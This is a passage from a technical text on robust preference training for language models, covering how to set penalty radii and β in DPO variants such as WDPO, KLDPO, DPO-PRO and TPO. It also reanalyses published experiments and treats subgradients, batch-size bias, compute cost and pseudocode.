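$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{reward error}|\big] \;\le\; \frac1c\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,c\,|\text{reward error}|}\big]\Big].$$

Keeping the policy close to the reference policy makes the first term small. The second term depends on the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant during training. This term can be large on a new subject, and penalising distance does not reduce it.

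Before raising $\beta$ or adding a closeness term, a developer can have annotators judge the reference policy's answers to a few hundred deployment prompts. If the answers are good, staying close to the reference policy helps preserve their quality. If most are wrong, the developer should first improve the reference policy with good example answers on those subjects, because a stronger closeness term would make the errors harder to correct.

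## Setting the weight of the penalty

Every robust method has a parameter that sets the strength of its penalty, but the same value has different effects in different methods. With a radius of 0.1, Jian and Yang's hinge allows for 10% of labels being reversed, and DPO-PRO lets a soft label of 0.5 move by 0.16. In WDPO, the penalty at that radius could be strong or negligible, depending on the scale of the model's embeddings. The weight also has to suit β, which determines how far a given margin moves the policy from the reference policy.

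### What each number measures

For the hinge, $\rho$ is the probability that a future user would reverse a label, which makes it the easiest weight to estimate. A developer can show a sample of training pairs to people who resemble the future users and count how often they disagree with the recorded label. With 400 pairs, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

This count can be too high because it includes ordinary disagreement that the policy may already have learned. Suppose that on a typical pair, 80% of annotators but only 72% of future users back the same response. A future user then contradicts a randomly chosen label 37% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.28 + 0.2 \times 0.72$). If the policy fits each label separately, the right radius is 0.37. If it averages over many similar pairs, its margin already reflects 80% support, and a radius of $1 - 0.72/0.80 = 0.10$ is enough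 to lower that to 72%. Held-out pairs help show which case is closer. If plain DPO gives its favoured responses an average probability of 0.95 on these pairs but annotators agree only 80% of the time, the policy is overconfident and the larger radius suits it better.

The radius $\rho$ in DPO-PRO is a squared distance, measured in standard deviations of a single vote. It allows a soft label $q$ to move by up to $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average of $k$ votes has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$, so a radius of $1/k$ covers one standard error. If that is the aim, $\rho = 0.1$ suits ten votes per pair, 0.03 suits about 33 and 0.008 suits 125. Kim and colleagues asked the judge ten times per pair in their health experiment and used a radius of 0.1, though they do not give this as their reason. Covering two standard errors would take a radius of 0.4. They mention that the set of allowed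 labels could also be defined by KL divergence. For small moves, KL divergence is half their $\chi^2$ divergence, so the KL radius should be about half as large to allow the same movement.

How strongly KLDPO reweights a batch depends on its temperature $\tau$ relative to the spread of the losses. If the losses in a batch are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the reweighted batch has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\tau^2)$ from equal weights, and its effective sample size is about a fraction $e^{-s^2/\tau^2}$ of the batch size. That fraction is 37% at $\tau = s$ and 2% at $\tau = s/2$, and keeping it above one half requires a temperature of at least $1.2\,s$. While margins are small, $s$ is proportional to β for any given policy, so a developer who raises β from 0.01 to 0.1 has to raise the temperature tenfold to get the same reweighting.

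A Wasserstein radius is a distance between embeddings. Doubling every embedding vector and halving the weights applied to them leaves the model's output unchanged but halves the gradient. This halves the penalty that Xu and colleagues derive and cuts the squared version in their code to a quarter. A radius tuned on one model therefore needs adjusting before it is used on another. One remedy is to set the radius as a fraction of the typical distance between the vectors of two synonyms. Another is to train plain DPO first and choose the coefficient that would make the penalty 10% of the final loss.

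Jian and Yang's group radius is the share of users who move from one group to another, so a developer can estimate it from forecasts of who will use the model. A reasonable starting value for the cap $\lambda$ in R³M is the one at which the share of capped pairs matches the share of labels that an audit found to be wrong.

### Values in published experiments

| Method and experiment | Weight | β | How the researchers used or chose it |
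|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO, Llama models | Gradient coefficient 0.005 and 0.01 (1B), 0.005 (3B) | 0.01 | Reported results for each value |
| KLDPO, Llama models | $\tau$ = 0.05 and 0.1 (1B), 0.005 (3B), 0.005 and 0.01 (8B) | 0.01 | Reported results for each value |
| DPO-PRO, general instructions | $\rho$ = 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 | 0.25 | Reported results for each value |
| DPO-PRO, health programme | $\rho$ = 0.1 | 0.25 | Used one fixed value |
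| TPO, emotion data | Label radius 0.001 to 0.2, prompt radius 0.0001 to 0.01, group radius 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.1 | Grid search on validation pairs without a shift |
| TPO, poisoned labels | Label radius 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.1 | Validation pairs with clean labels |
| TPO, general instructions | Label radius 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.1 | Reported two non-zero radii per model |

None of these choices used an estimate of the shift the method was meant to withstand. Jian and Yang selected their settings by preference accuracy, the share of validation pairs with a positive margin. This measure barely depends on the label radius. A radius of 0.01 gives a best margin of 4.60 and a radius of 0.2 gives 1.39, but both margins are positive, so both rank the pair correctly. Any difference in accuracy between the two radii can come only from side effects of training. Choosing by validation loss would favour small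 radii, because without a shift the penalty can help only by reducing overfitting.

Their search also left out radii large enough to cover the group shift they tested. The training mix of six groups was 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and the test mix was uniform. The total variation distance between the two is 0.32, but the largest group radius in the search was 0.2. In the poisoning experiment, the attacker flipped up to 40% of labels, and the largest label radius was again 0.2. A robust method can still help against a shift outside its uncertainty set, but the worst-case guarantee no longer applies.

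Jian and Yang varied one radius at a time and found that the label radius mattered most. Moderate label radii improved accuracy under shift and large ones reduced it, while the group radius had little effect. They leave a principled rule for choosing the radii to future work.

Training length also limits the margins. For the 1B model, Xu and colleagues trained WDPO and KLDPO for two epochs (passes through the data), which was the best early-stopping point for DPO. A weight that works after two epochs may be too small after six, because the margins have had longer to grow.

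### The DPO-PRO sweep

Kim and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of weights. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs covering many kinds of instruction. They took the true soft labels from the reward model Eurus 7B and flipped each preference with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6 before training. They compared DPO-PRO with plain DPO and Dr. DPO.

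The table gives the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained policy's response above the preferred response in the dataset, the average reward, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model.

| Measure | Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.008 | $\rho$ = 0.03 | $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, reward model (%) | 0 | 29.80 | 29.40 | 32.56 | 31.31 | 27.20 |
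| | 0.3 | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.76 | 27.70 | 27.04 |
| | 0.6 | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02 | 23.21 | 24.06 |
| Average reward | 0 | 877.01 | 897.67 | 923.70 | 912.65 | 781.28 |
| | 0.3 | 729.12 | 753.77 | 713.00 | 695.00 | 656.32 |
| | 0.6 | 400.44 | 419.05 | 446.65 | 499.59 | 499.36 |
| Win rate, GPT-4o-mini (%) | 0 | 43.77 | 44.85 | 43.24 | 41.71 | 40.33 |
| | 0.3 | 36.19 | 38.84 | 35.17 | 33.33 | 33.54 |
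| | 0.6 | 26.97 | 25.51 | 28.75 | 28.98 | 27.97 |

DPO-PRO beats the baselines on every measure only at a noise rate of 0.6. At 0.3, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat every version of DPO-PRO on the two reward-model measures and on the judge's measure, contrary to Kim and colleagues' claim that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level. With no noise, DPO-PRO with either of the two smaller radii wins on the reward-model measures but loses on the judge's.

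A noise rate of 0.6 is an odd test of robustness, because it reverses most of the labels. If the reward model is certain about a pair, the better response has a soft label after flipping of 0.7 at the lower noise rate and 0.4 at the higher one. The best margins in favour of the better response are then as follows.

| Noise | DPO | $\rho$ = 0.008 | $\rho$ = 0.03 | $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
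| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0 |

When the fraction of reversed labels is 0.3, most labels are still correct, so a larger margin is better, and the average reward falls steadily as the radius grows. At 0.6 most labels are wrong, and the best policy is the one that learns least from them. The average reward then rises from 400 to about 500 as the margin approaches zero, and the two largest radii give almost the same result. The comparison leaves out the model before preference training, which learned nothing from the reversed labels and might have outperformed all five trained policies.

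The radius also determines which nearly tied pairs the policy ignores. At $\rho = 0.1$, these are the pairs with soft labels from about 0.35 to 0.65. With ten votes per pair, the policy ignores only five-to-five splits at the two smaller radii, but also ignores six-to-four splits at the largest. At a noise rate of 0.3 and $\rho = 0.1$, it ignores even a pair with 70% true support, since flipping lowers the pair's soft label to 0.58.

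It is unclear whether the penalty caused the differences with no noise. The reward model's scores average in the hundreds. If the researchers put such scores into the Bradley–Terry formula without rescaling them, almost every label would be close to 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO would be almost identical to DPO. The range from 27.20% to 32.56% would then mostly reflect chance variation between training runs. Even for a soft label of 0.9, the smallest radius lowers the best margin only from 2.20 to 1.93, which seems too small a change to explain a gain of almost three points.

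The Dr. DPO baseline may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues write its loss with KLDPO's positive exponent instead of the negative exponent needed to defend against flipped labels. If their code follows this formula, they tested a different method from the published Dr. DPO.

### The public-health task

In the health experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 9,500 pairs of formulas written for 190 instructions. To evaluate a formula, they simulated a programme with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. GPT-4o-mini then compared the outcome with that of a formula from the training data.

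| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO wins clearly with noise but loses clearly without it. Its win rate rises by 28.6 points when the labels get worse, and nothing in its loss function explains why. The extra noise moves the soft labels towards one half, which keeps the policy closer to the reference, but if this were enough to improve the formulas, DPO with clean labels should not have reached 55%. Small samples may account for part of the result. If the researchers held out a fifth of the instructions for testing, each win rate would have a standard error of about 8 points.

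The formulas are easier to interpret. When the instruction was to favour young and elderly mothers, the DPO model trained on noisy labels also gave extra weight to low education and low income. DPO-PRO dropped the income term but kept the education term. When the instruction was to favour midday calls to mothers registered through an NGO, DPO gave the most weight to calls between 10:30 and 12:30, while DPO-PRO used only the slot that begins at 12:30. Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO-PRO interprets ambiguous instructions more narrowly. Such caution is sensible for this task, but two examples are little evidence for that conclusion.

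### What theory says about the radius

Most of the theory for robust preference training concerns how fast the estimated parameters converge as the number of pairs $n$ grows. Xu and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for KLDPO, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. The $n^{-1/4}$ rate also holds for WDPO. Their proof assumes that the response features vary in every direction under every distribution in the uncertainty set, not just in the training data.

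The bound for WDPO is also very loose. If $\beta = 0.1$, the parameter vector has length at most 1, and the average squared feature difference is at least 0.1 in every direction, then at 95% confidence the theorem limits the squared error to about $20{,}600/\sqrt{n}$. The squared distance between two vectors of length at most 1 can't exceed 4, so the theorem adds no information with fewer than about 27 million pairs.

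A later proof removes the gap in rates. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, propose DRO-REBEL, which uses squared error to fit differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. They first prove a bound on the squared parameter error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and then a faster one of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Under the faster bound, the parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, as it does without robustness. Sahu and Wells say that the same argument gives this rate for WDPO and KLDPO, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof, not the methods.

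These results still assume linear rewards, log-linear policies and good coverage of the features. Sahu and Wells add that the squared loss improves the constants, because its curvature is the same everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens at large margins. None of these rates helps with choosing a radius, because they measure the distance between the estimated parameters and the best parameters for a given radius. Those best parameters could be far from what future users want.

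Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the quantity that matters for this choice, the excess loss on the target distribution. For a training distribution $P_S$, a target distribution $P_T$ and an order-1 Wasserstein radius $r$, their bound has the form

$$\underbrace{L \min_{P:\,W_1(P,P_S)\le r} W_1(P,P_T)}_{\text{sensitivity to shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{C(r)}_{\text{cost of regularisation}} \;+\; \text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

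Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves. The minimum equals the true shift minus the radius, or zero once the radius is at least as large as the shift. The term $C(r)$ keeps growing, so a radius beyond the true shift only makes the bound worse. The remaining terms include sampling error and the gap between the lowest achievable losses on the two distributions.

The hinge makes the same trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose that every label is one-sided, training reaches the best margin $m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, and users then reverse a share $t$ of the labels. The expected loss is

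$$-\log(1-\rho) \;+\; t\,\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The first term is the loss without any shift, and the second is the loss that the reversals add. For $t = 0.2$ they come to:

| Radius $\rho$ | Loss without a shift | Added by the reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
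| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The total is lowest when the radius equals the true reversal rate. It changes fairly little near that point, so a rough estimate is good enough, but a very small radius makes the total much higher.

Li and colleagues point out that most guarantees for robust optimisation need a radius that shrinks as the dataset grows, as the one behind WDPO's gradient penalty does. Some of these radii are impractical. One standard result for general problems sets the radius in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the dimension of the data. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, that factor is 0.99, and halving it would take $2^{1000}$ times as much data. For structured models such as linear ones, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, which gives a factor of 0.01 for the same dataset.

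Robust satisficing is an alternative to DRO in which the developer names a tolerable loss instead of a radius. Training then keeps the loss on the training distribution within that limit and minimises the extra loss per unit of shift. For one-sided labels with random reversals, this again reduces to the hinge. Tolerating a loss of $\ell_0$ is equivalent to setting $\rho = 1 - e^{-\ell_0}$, so a tolerable loss of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.18. This suits a developer who can say how much loss of accuracy is acceptable but doesn't know how much the product's users will differ from the training distribution.

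Li and colleagues find that DRO does better than satisficing when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known but people have underestimated the size. Their experiments concern stock ordering, not language models. Li and colleagues also stress that no method can learn reliably for every possible target without any information about the shift.

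### Changing β between pairs or during training

A single $\beta$ gives the penalty the same weight for every pair, even if the reference policy is good on one subject and poor on another. The derivation of DPO still holds if $\beta$ depends on the prompt, because both responses in a pair share the same $\beta$ and the same $Z(x)$. A developer could use $\beta = 0.5$ for emails, where the reference policy writes well, and $\beta = 0.1$ for tenancy law, where it needs larger corrections.

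Varying $\beta$ between pairs with the same prompt can create contradictions. Suppose response A beats B and B beats C, each by a reward of 1, so A beats C by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ for the first two pairs, each log-ratio gap should be 10, which puts A ahead of C by 20. But if the pair of A and C has $\beta = 0.2$, its target gap is 10. No policy can meet all three targets, so training produces a compromise between them.

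Published methods differ in which pairs they give a larger β. Rho's reweighting, described earlier, has the same effect as lowering β on close pairs and raising it on clear ones. Xu and colleagues cite a method by Wu and colleagues (2024) that adjusts β to the quality of the data. Sahu and Wells cite another, by Hong and colleagues (2024), that rescales pairs according to how ambiguous the feedback is.

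DPO-PRO works in the opposite direction from Rho's method. At $\rho = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its best policy moves as far from the reference as it would under ordinary soft labels with a larger β. The equivalent β is about 0.15 for a soft label of 0.9, about 0.19 for 0.8, and infinite for 0.6. A developer who combines DPO-PRO with an adaptive β should check that the two adjustments don't cancel out.

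Changing β during training alters every margin, since a margin is β times a log-ratio gap. If a pair has a gap of 20 and β rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its margin rises from 2 to 4 although the policy has not changed. Under a hinge with radius 0.1, its gradient weight drops from 0.02 to −0.08, so training starts to undo what the policy has learned. Small, gradual changes to β are safer, and the developer should track the log-ratio gaps as well as the margins.

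Some algorithms change the closeness constraint while leaving its coefficient fixed. REBEL, the method that Sahu and Wells extend, measures each update against the current policy instead of a fixed reference. With step size $\eta$, the target log-ratio gap for one round is $\eta\,\Delta r$ relative to the previous policy, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. If every round fits the same rewards exactly, the gap relative to the starting policy is $T\eta\,\Delta r$ after $T$ rounds. This matches DPO with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the equivalent $\beta$ is 2 after one round and 0.1 after 20, so the number of rounds is also a setting to tune.

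KLDPO's temperature can adapt in a similar way. Solving for the temperature that gives a fixed KL divergence in each batch stops the shift from growing as the losses spread out. For a divergence of $\rho$, a good first guess is $\tau = s/\sqrt{2\rho}$.

### Choosing a weight without data from the target

A developer who has no sample from the future users can still work out how large a shift would justify the penalty. Since each reversed label adds $m$ to a pair's loss, a trained policy's expected loss on held-out pairs when users reverse a random share $t$ of the labels is

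$$\text{mean loss} + t \times \text{mean margin}.$$

The mean held-out loss and mean margin give the expected loss at every reversal rate $t$, without simulating flips or retraining. Suppose that plain DPO has a mean loss of 0.45 and a mean margin of 1.8, and a penalised policy has 0.50 and 0.9. The penalised policy's loss is 0.05 higher without a shift, but rises by 0.9 less per unit of $t$. It therefore has the lower loss once users reverse more than $0.05/0.9$, or about 6%, of the labels. It is much easier to judge whether 6% is plausible than to guess a radius.

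The following procedure chooses the label radius and β together:

1. Estimate what share of labels future users might reverse. If nobody can relabel a sample, write down a plausible range.
2. Take a radius from that estimate and compute the best margin $m^*$. If the reversal rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, the formula in the previous table gives a radius of about 0.12, which keeps the loss within about 0.12 of the best choice for any rate in the range. A radius of 0.01 could miss by 0.78.
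3. Decide how far the log-ratios of two responses may move apart, and set β to $m^*$ divided by that gap. With $\rho = 0.12$ the best margin is 1.99. Allowing 0.05 per token over 200 tokens gives a gap of 10, so β should be about 0.2.
4. Train plain DPO and three penalised policies, with half, one and two times the radius, for the same number of steps.
5. Look at the margins on the training pairs. If they stay far below $m^*$, the penalty has hardly acted and the length of training is setting the margins.
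6. Compare the mean loss and mean margin of the four policies on held-out pairs, and choose the one that does best over the plausible range.

Step 6 works for any penalty, so the same comparison can be used to choose between two values of KLDPO's temperature. It assumes that reversals are equally likely on all pairs. More realistically, users differ on only a few topics, and computing the mean margin for each topic covers that case. If greetings make up 5% of the pairs and have a mean margin of 3, a complete reversal of taste in greetings adds 0.15 to the average loss. For a policy with a mean margin of 1 on greetings, the same reversal would add only 0.05.

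Random reversals don't test for changes in prompts or wording, so penalty weights for those changes need a different test. If the data include groups, subjects or dates, the developer can leave out one part at a time, train on the rest with each candidate weight, and compare the losses on the part left out. The parts should differ from one another about as much as deployment will differ from the training data. For example, leaving out one of twenty cookery topics would favour a small weight, even if users will ask about tenancy law after deployment.

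## Training when the penalty is not differentiable everywhere

Preference training normally starts from the reference policy, so every margin begins at zero, where the hinge and the absolute-value penalty have kinks. Jian and Yang, for example, use the same fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the reference. A penalty has no single slope at a kink, so the code has to specify one for the first update. This choice has little effect on the final policy. Computing worst cases on small batches can do more harm, and some penalties add a lot of computation.

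### The first two updates

When DPO-PRO is trained with $\rho = 0.1$ on a pair with a soft label of $q = 0.6$, the adversary shifts the label by $c = 0.155$, down if the margin is positive and up if it is negative, so the best margin is zero. Training starts at a margin of exactly zero, which the formula of Kim and colleagues treats as negative. The label therefore becomes 0.755 and the gradient weight is $0.755 - 0.5 = 0.255$. DPO with ordinary soft labels has a weight of 0.1, so the first DPO-PRO update pushes the margin up about 2.5 times as hard. The margin is then positive, so the label drops to 0.445 and the second update pushes the margin back down.

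The tie rule also depends on which response the dataset lists first. If the more popular response comes second, $q$ is 0.4 and the rule raises it to 0.555, so the first update favours the less popular response. In the table, positive margins and weights favour the more popular response, and each update moves the margin by 0.1 times the weight.

| Loss | First weight | Margin after one update | Second weight |
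|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with soft labels | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| DPO-PRO, popular response listed first | 0.255 | 0.025 | −0.061 |
| DPO-PRO, popular response listed second | −0.055 | −0.005 | 0.256 |
| DPO-PRO with the penalty coded as $c\lvert m\rvert$ | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.057 |

The first weights for the two orders average 0.1, so randomising the order of the responses cancels the effect across a large batch. The last row does not depend on the order, because software libraries usually set the slope of the absolute value to zero at zero.

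If training repeats the update on this pair, the margin never settles. In the second row, it falls for five updates after the first jump to slightly below zero, then jumps up again. It stays between about −0.006 and 0.026, and a learning rate ten times smaller makes this range ten times narrower. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.026 is a log-ratio gap of 0.26 nats, so the movement is harmless.

Kim and colleagues trained for one epoch, so they used each pair only once, after updates on other pairs had already moved that pair's margin. Early in training these margins are tiny and their signs are largely random, so the penalty adds 0.155 to some gradient weights and subtracts it from others, and these changes mostly cancel out. The penalty has a consistent effect only once similar pairs have margins of the same sign.

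Rounding can be a bigger problem than the kink. Between 128 and 256, the 16-bit number format that Kim and colleagues used for their models can represent only whole numbers. If the code also sums log-probabilities in this format, a response's total log-probability can be off by half a nat when it is near −200. With their $\beta$ of 0.25, margins then change in steps of 0.25. Summing in 32-bit precision avoids this.

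The hinge is simpler. With a one-sided label and a radius of 0.1, the first gradient weight is 0.5 if the code sets the hinge's slope at the kink to 0, and 0.4 if it sets the slope to 1. The slope is usually set to 0. In PyTorch, `relu` has a slope of 0 there, `maximum` has 0.5 and `clamp` has 1. With either slope, the margin rises towards 2.20, away from the kink at zero. It stays near zero only if the radius is at least 0.5 or the votes on the pair are divided.

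### Subgradients and smoothing

A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of any line that touches the function there and never rises above it. The function has a range of subgradients at a kink and just one everywhere else. For the example pair at a margin of zero, the subgradients of the DPO-PRO loss run from −0.255 to 0.055. This range includes zero, which confirms that the best margin is zero. The gradient weight is minus the slope, so every first weight in the table for DPO-PRO corresponds to a valid subgradient.

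A subgradient step can increase the loss. In the second row of the table, the first update raises the robust loss from 0.693 to 0.695. Subgradient methods still converge on convex problems if the step size shrinks or if one averages the parameters over all the updates. Mandal and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, this average comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For neural-network reward models, they keep the best model found during training instead of the average.

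Another option is to round off the kink, for example by replacing $|m|$ with $\sqrt{m^2+\mu^2}-\mu$ for a small $\mu$. The best margin for the example pair is then about 0.06 at $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.008 at $\mu = 0.01$, so the policy almost keeps the reference policy's odds. With the step size used above, the margin settles when $\mu = 0.01$ but keeps jumping when $\mu = 0.001$, because each step is then longer than the width of the rounded part.

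Smoothing a label penalty is optional because the hovering does no harm. Smoothing is more useful for a maximum over groups or pairs, because a hard maximum can shift all the weight at once when two losses cross. KLDPO's exponential weights are a smooth version of such a maximum.

The root-mean-square penalty that Xu and colleagues derive contains a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. If the code differentiates through the reference policy as well as the trained one, all the gradient norms are zero at the start of training. The chain rule then multiplies infinity by zero, and the update is undefined. Adding a small constant inside the root prevents this, as does the squared penalty in their code.

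### Holding the worst case fixed

A robust loss has the form $F(\theta) = \max_p f(\theta, p)$, where $p$ is the adversary's choice. The worst case $\hat p$ changes as the policy changes, so it may seem that the gradient should include this change. Danskin's theorem shows that it need not. If the set of choices is closed and bounded, $f$ is smooth in $\theta$, and the maximiser $\hat p$ is unique, then

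$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, p)\Big|_{p = \hat p}.$$

Since $\hat p$ is already the adversary's best choice, small changes in it have no first-order effect on the maximum. The code can therefore compute $\hat p$, treat it as a constant and differentiate only the policy's loss.

Kim and colleagues use the theorem to prove that DPO-PRO's gradient is exact. They say that the worst-case label is unique because the loss is linear in $p$, but this is true only when the slope is nonzero. The slope is $-m$, where $m$ is the margin, so at a margin of zero every allowed label gives the same loss. The proof therefore fails at the point where training starts, although any of these labels still gives a valid subgradient.

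Danskin's theorem also explains why KLDPO's code must hold its weights fixed when computing the gradient. The theorem applies to the adversary's whole objective, including the penalty for unequal weights, but the published algorithm keeps only the weighted loss, so differentiating through the weights would give the wrong gradient. Code can instead differentiate the logarithm of the average exponentiated loss, which gives the right gradient automatically.

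The theorem applies only approximately to TPO's search for a damaging prompt, because Jian and Yang take one ascent step, which generally stops short of the maximum. More steps would get closer, but could end at a local maximum unless the penalty for moving the prompt curves more sharply than the loss.

When the worst case has a closed form, there is also no need to train an adversary alongside the policy. Xu and colleagues consider alternating between training the two unstable and impractical for language models. In their problem, the adversary would be an entire data distribution, with no parameters to update. Alternating is easier with groups, where the adversary is only a few group weights.

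### Worst cases in small batches

DPO-PRO and the hinge compute a worst case for each pair separately, so the average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the dataset. Methods that compare pairs with one another lack this property. Suppose 10% of pairs have a loss of 3, the rest have a loss of zero, and the adversary can move 0.2 of the weight. The worst case over the whole dataset is $0.3 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.90$. A batch with no high-loss pairs has a worst case of zero, because every pair the adversary could move weight to has zero loss.

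| Batch size | Chance of no high-loss pair | Average worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| Whole dataset | – | 0.90 |

Small batches therefore make the objective less conservative than its radius implies, and they are most likely to miss rare problems. On average, they also underestimate the smooth objective of KLDPO and the root mean square in WDPO, because the logarithm and the square root are concave. If half the pairs have a gradient norm of 1 and half have a norm of 3, the root mean square is 2.24 over the dataset but averages 2.12 in batches of two. The squared penalty in the code of Xu and colleagues does not have this bias.

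Mandal and colleagues prove that for a batch of $n$ pairs the bias is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Halving this bound from its value at 64 pairs takes a batch of about 365. For robust DPO, their theorem requires

$$\frac{n}{\log n} \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \frac{\beta^2 (2B+J)^2 (1+2\rho)^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $B$ limits the length of the parameter vector and $J$ is the largest difference between the reference policy's log-probabilities for two responses in a pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 1$, $J = 100$, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives batches of about 250,000 pairs if the constant is 1. Nobody trains with batches that large, so the theorem is more useful for its scaling than for choosing a batch size. Since the number of updates also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, halving the error takes at least 16 times as many pairs in total. Mandal and colleagues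 point out that the bias bound does not depend on the type of reward model, so it also applies to neural networks.

The relevant batch size is the number of pairs compared at once, which can be much smaller than the number used for each update. In their experiment on general instructions, Kim and colleagues processed two pairs at a time on each device and accumulated gradients over four rounds. This does not affect DPO-PRO, but if the code for their Dr. DPO baseline computed its exponential weights within each round, it compared each pair with only one other.

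The simplest fix is to collect the losses from all devices before computing the weights. With accumulated gradients, this requires an extra forward pass to get all the losses first. KLDPO can instead divide each $e^{\ell/\tau}$ by a running average over recent batches, so a batch of unusually hard pairs gets more weight than an easy one.

### Computing cost

Jian and Yang measured the extra training time for a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two H100 processors. Compared with DPO, group weights added about 3.5 minutes, group weights and the prompt search together added 13.8, and all three parts of TPO added 14.9. The prompt search added about 10 minutes and the label hinge about one. One minute is long for a few arithmetic operations per pair, so it may be variation between runs. Kim and colleagues call the extra computation in DPO-PRO negligible without giving timings, which is plausible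 because it also adds only a few operations per pair.

Reweighting takes little arithmetic, but the software can be slow. Mandal and colleagues use CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation library, to find the worst-case weights, and Jian and Yang use it to keep the group weights within their radius. If Jian and Yang's timed run covered 60,000 pairs in batches of 64, the group step took about 0.2 seconds per update. For total variation within a batch, sorting the losses gives the exact answer without a solver.

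The prompt search takes more computation because it needs extra passes through the network. If a forward pass is one unit of work and a full backward pass is two, DPO takes about four units per response, including one for the reference policy. This falls to three if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities once and stores them. TPO can't use stored values because it changes the prompt at every update and runs the reference policy on the changed prompt too. It takes about eight units with one ascent step, and each further step adds about four.

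A gradient penalty requires second derivatives, because training has to differentiate a gradient. The software must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory, and some fast implementations of attention do not support second derivatives. Xu and colleagues report only KLDPO results for their 8-billion-parameter model, citing computational constraints.

TPO's single ascent step avoids the second derivatives, and for small moves it has the same effect as a squared gradient penalty whose coefficient is half the step size. So when the step is applied to the embeddings of both prompt and response, a step size of 0.01 approximates WDPO's squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.005.

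### One training step

The following pseudocode combines a label penalty, a prompt search and group weights. Setting a radius to zero turns off the corresponding part.

```
for each pair (x, y1, y2, q) in the batch:
    delta = 0
    repeat K times:                      # prompt search
        delta += step * gradient of [robust_loss(x + delta)
                                     - gamma/2 * |delta|^2]
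        if |delta|^2 > 2 * prompt_radius: scale delta back
    m = margin(x + delta, y1, y2)        # policy and reference
    c = sqrt(label_radius * q * (1 - q))
    p = q - c if m > 0;  q + c if m < 0;  q if m = 0
    p = clip(p, 0, 1)
    loss = p * phi(m) + (1 - p) * phi(-m)

collect the losses from all devices
multiply each group weight by exp(group_step * group mean loss)
rescale the weights and keep them within the group radius
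total = sum of (group weight * group mean loss)
update the policy on total, with delta, p and weights fixed
```

`robust_loss` is the pair's loss including its label penalty. Setting $p = q$ at a tie makes the first update the same as DPO's, whichever response is listed first. For yes-or-no labels, listing the preferred response first and setting $p$ to $1-\rho$ when $m > 0$ and to 1 otherwise gives the hinge.

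### Signs of failure

The robust loss alone is a poor guide during training, because it can rise when the adversary changes its choice even though the policy has improved. It helps to also log the ordinary DPO loss, the spread of the margins and the effective number of pairs in each batch, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that sum to one. In the five-pair batch from the section on reweighting, KLDPO at $\tau = 1$ has an effective number of only 1.8.

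| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Margins stay near zero on close calls | Normal for soft labels that the penalty holds at zero |
| Margins stay near zero on one-sided pairs | Hinge radius of one half or more; learning rate too low; some labels reversed by a data-processing error |
| Margins jump back and forth across zero by large amounts | Learning rate too high; log-probabilities summed in 16-bit precision |
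| One pair gets most of the weight | Temperature too low for the spread of losses; radius too large; wrong label |
| One group gets nearly all the weight but its loss does not fall | Real disagreement within the group; group step size too large |
| The loss spikes | Exponential weights that do not sum to one; a rare high-loss pair in a small batch |
| The first update is undefined | Square root of a zero gradient norm |
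| Results change with the number of devices | Each device computes its own worst case |
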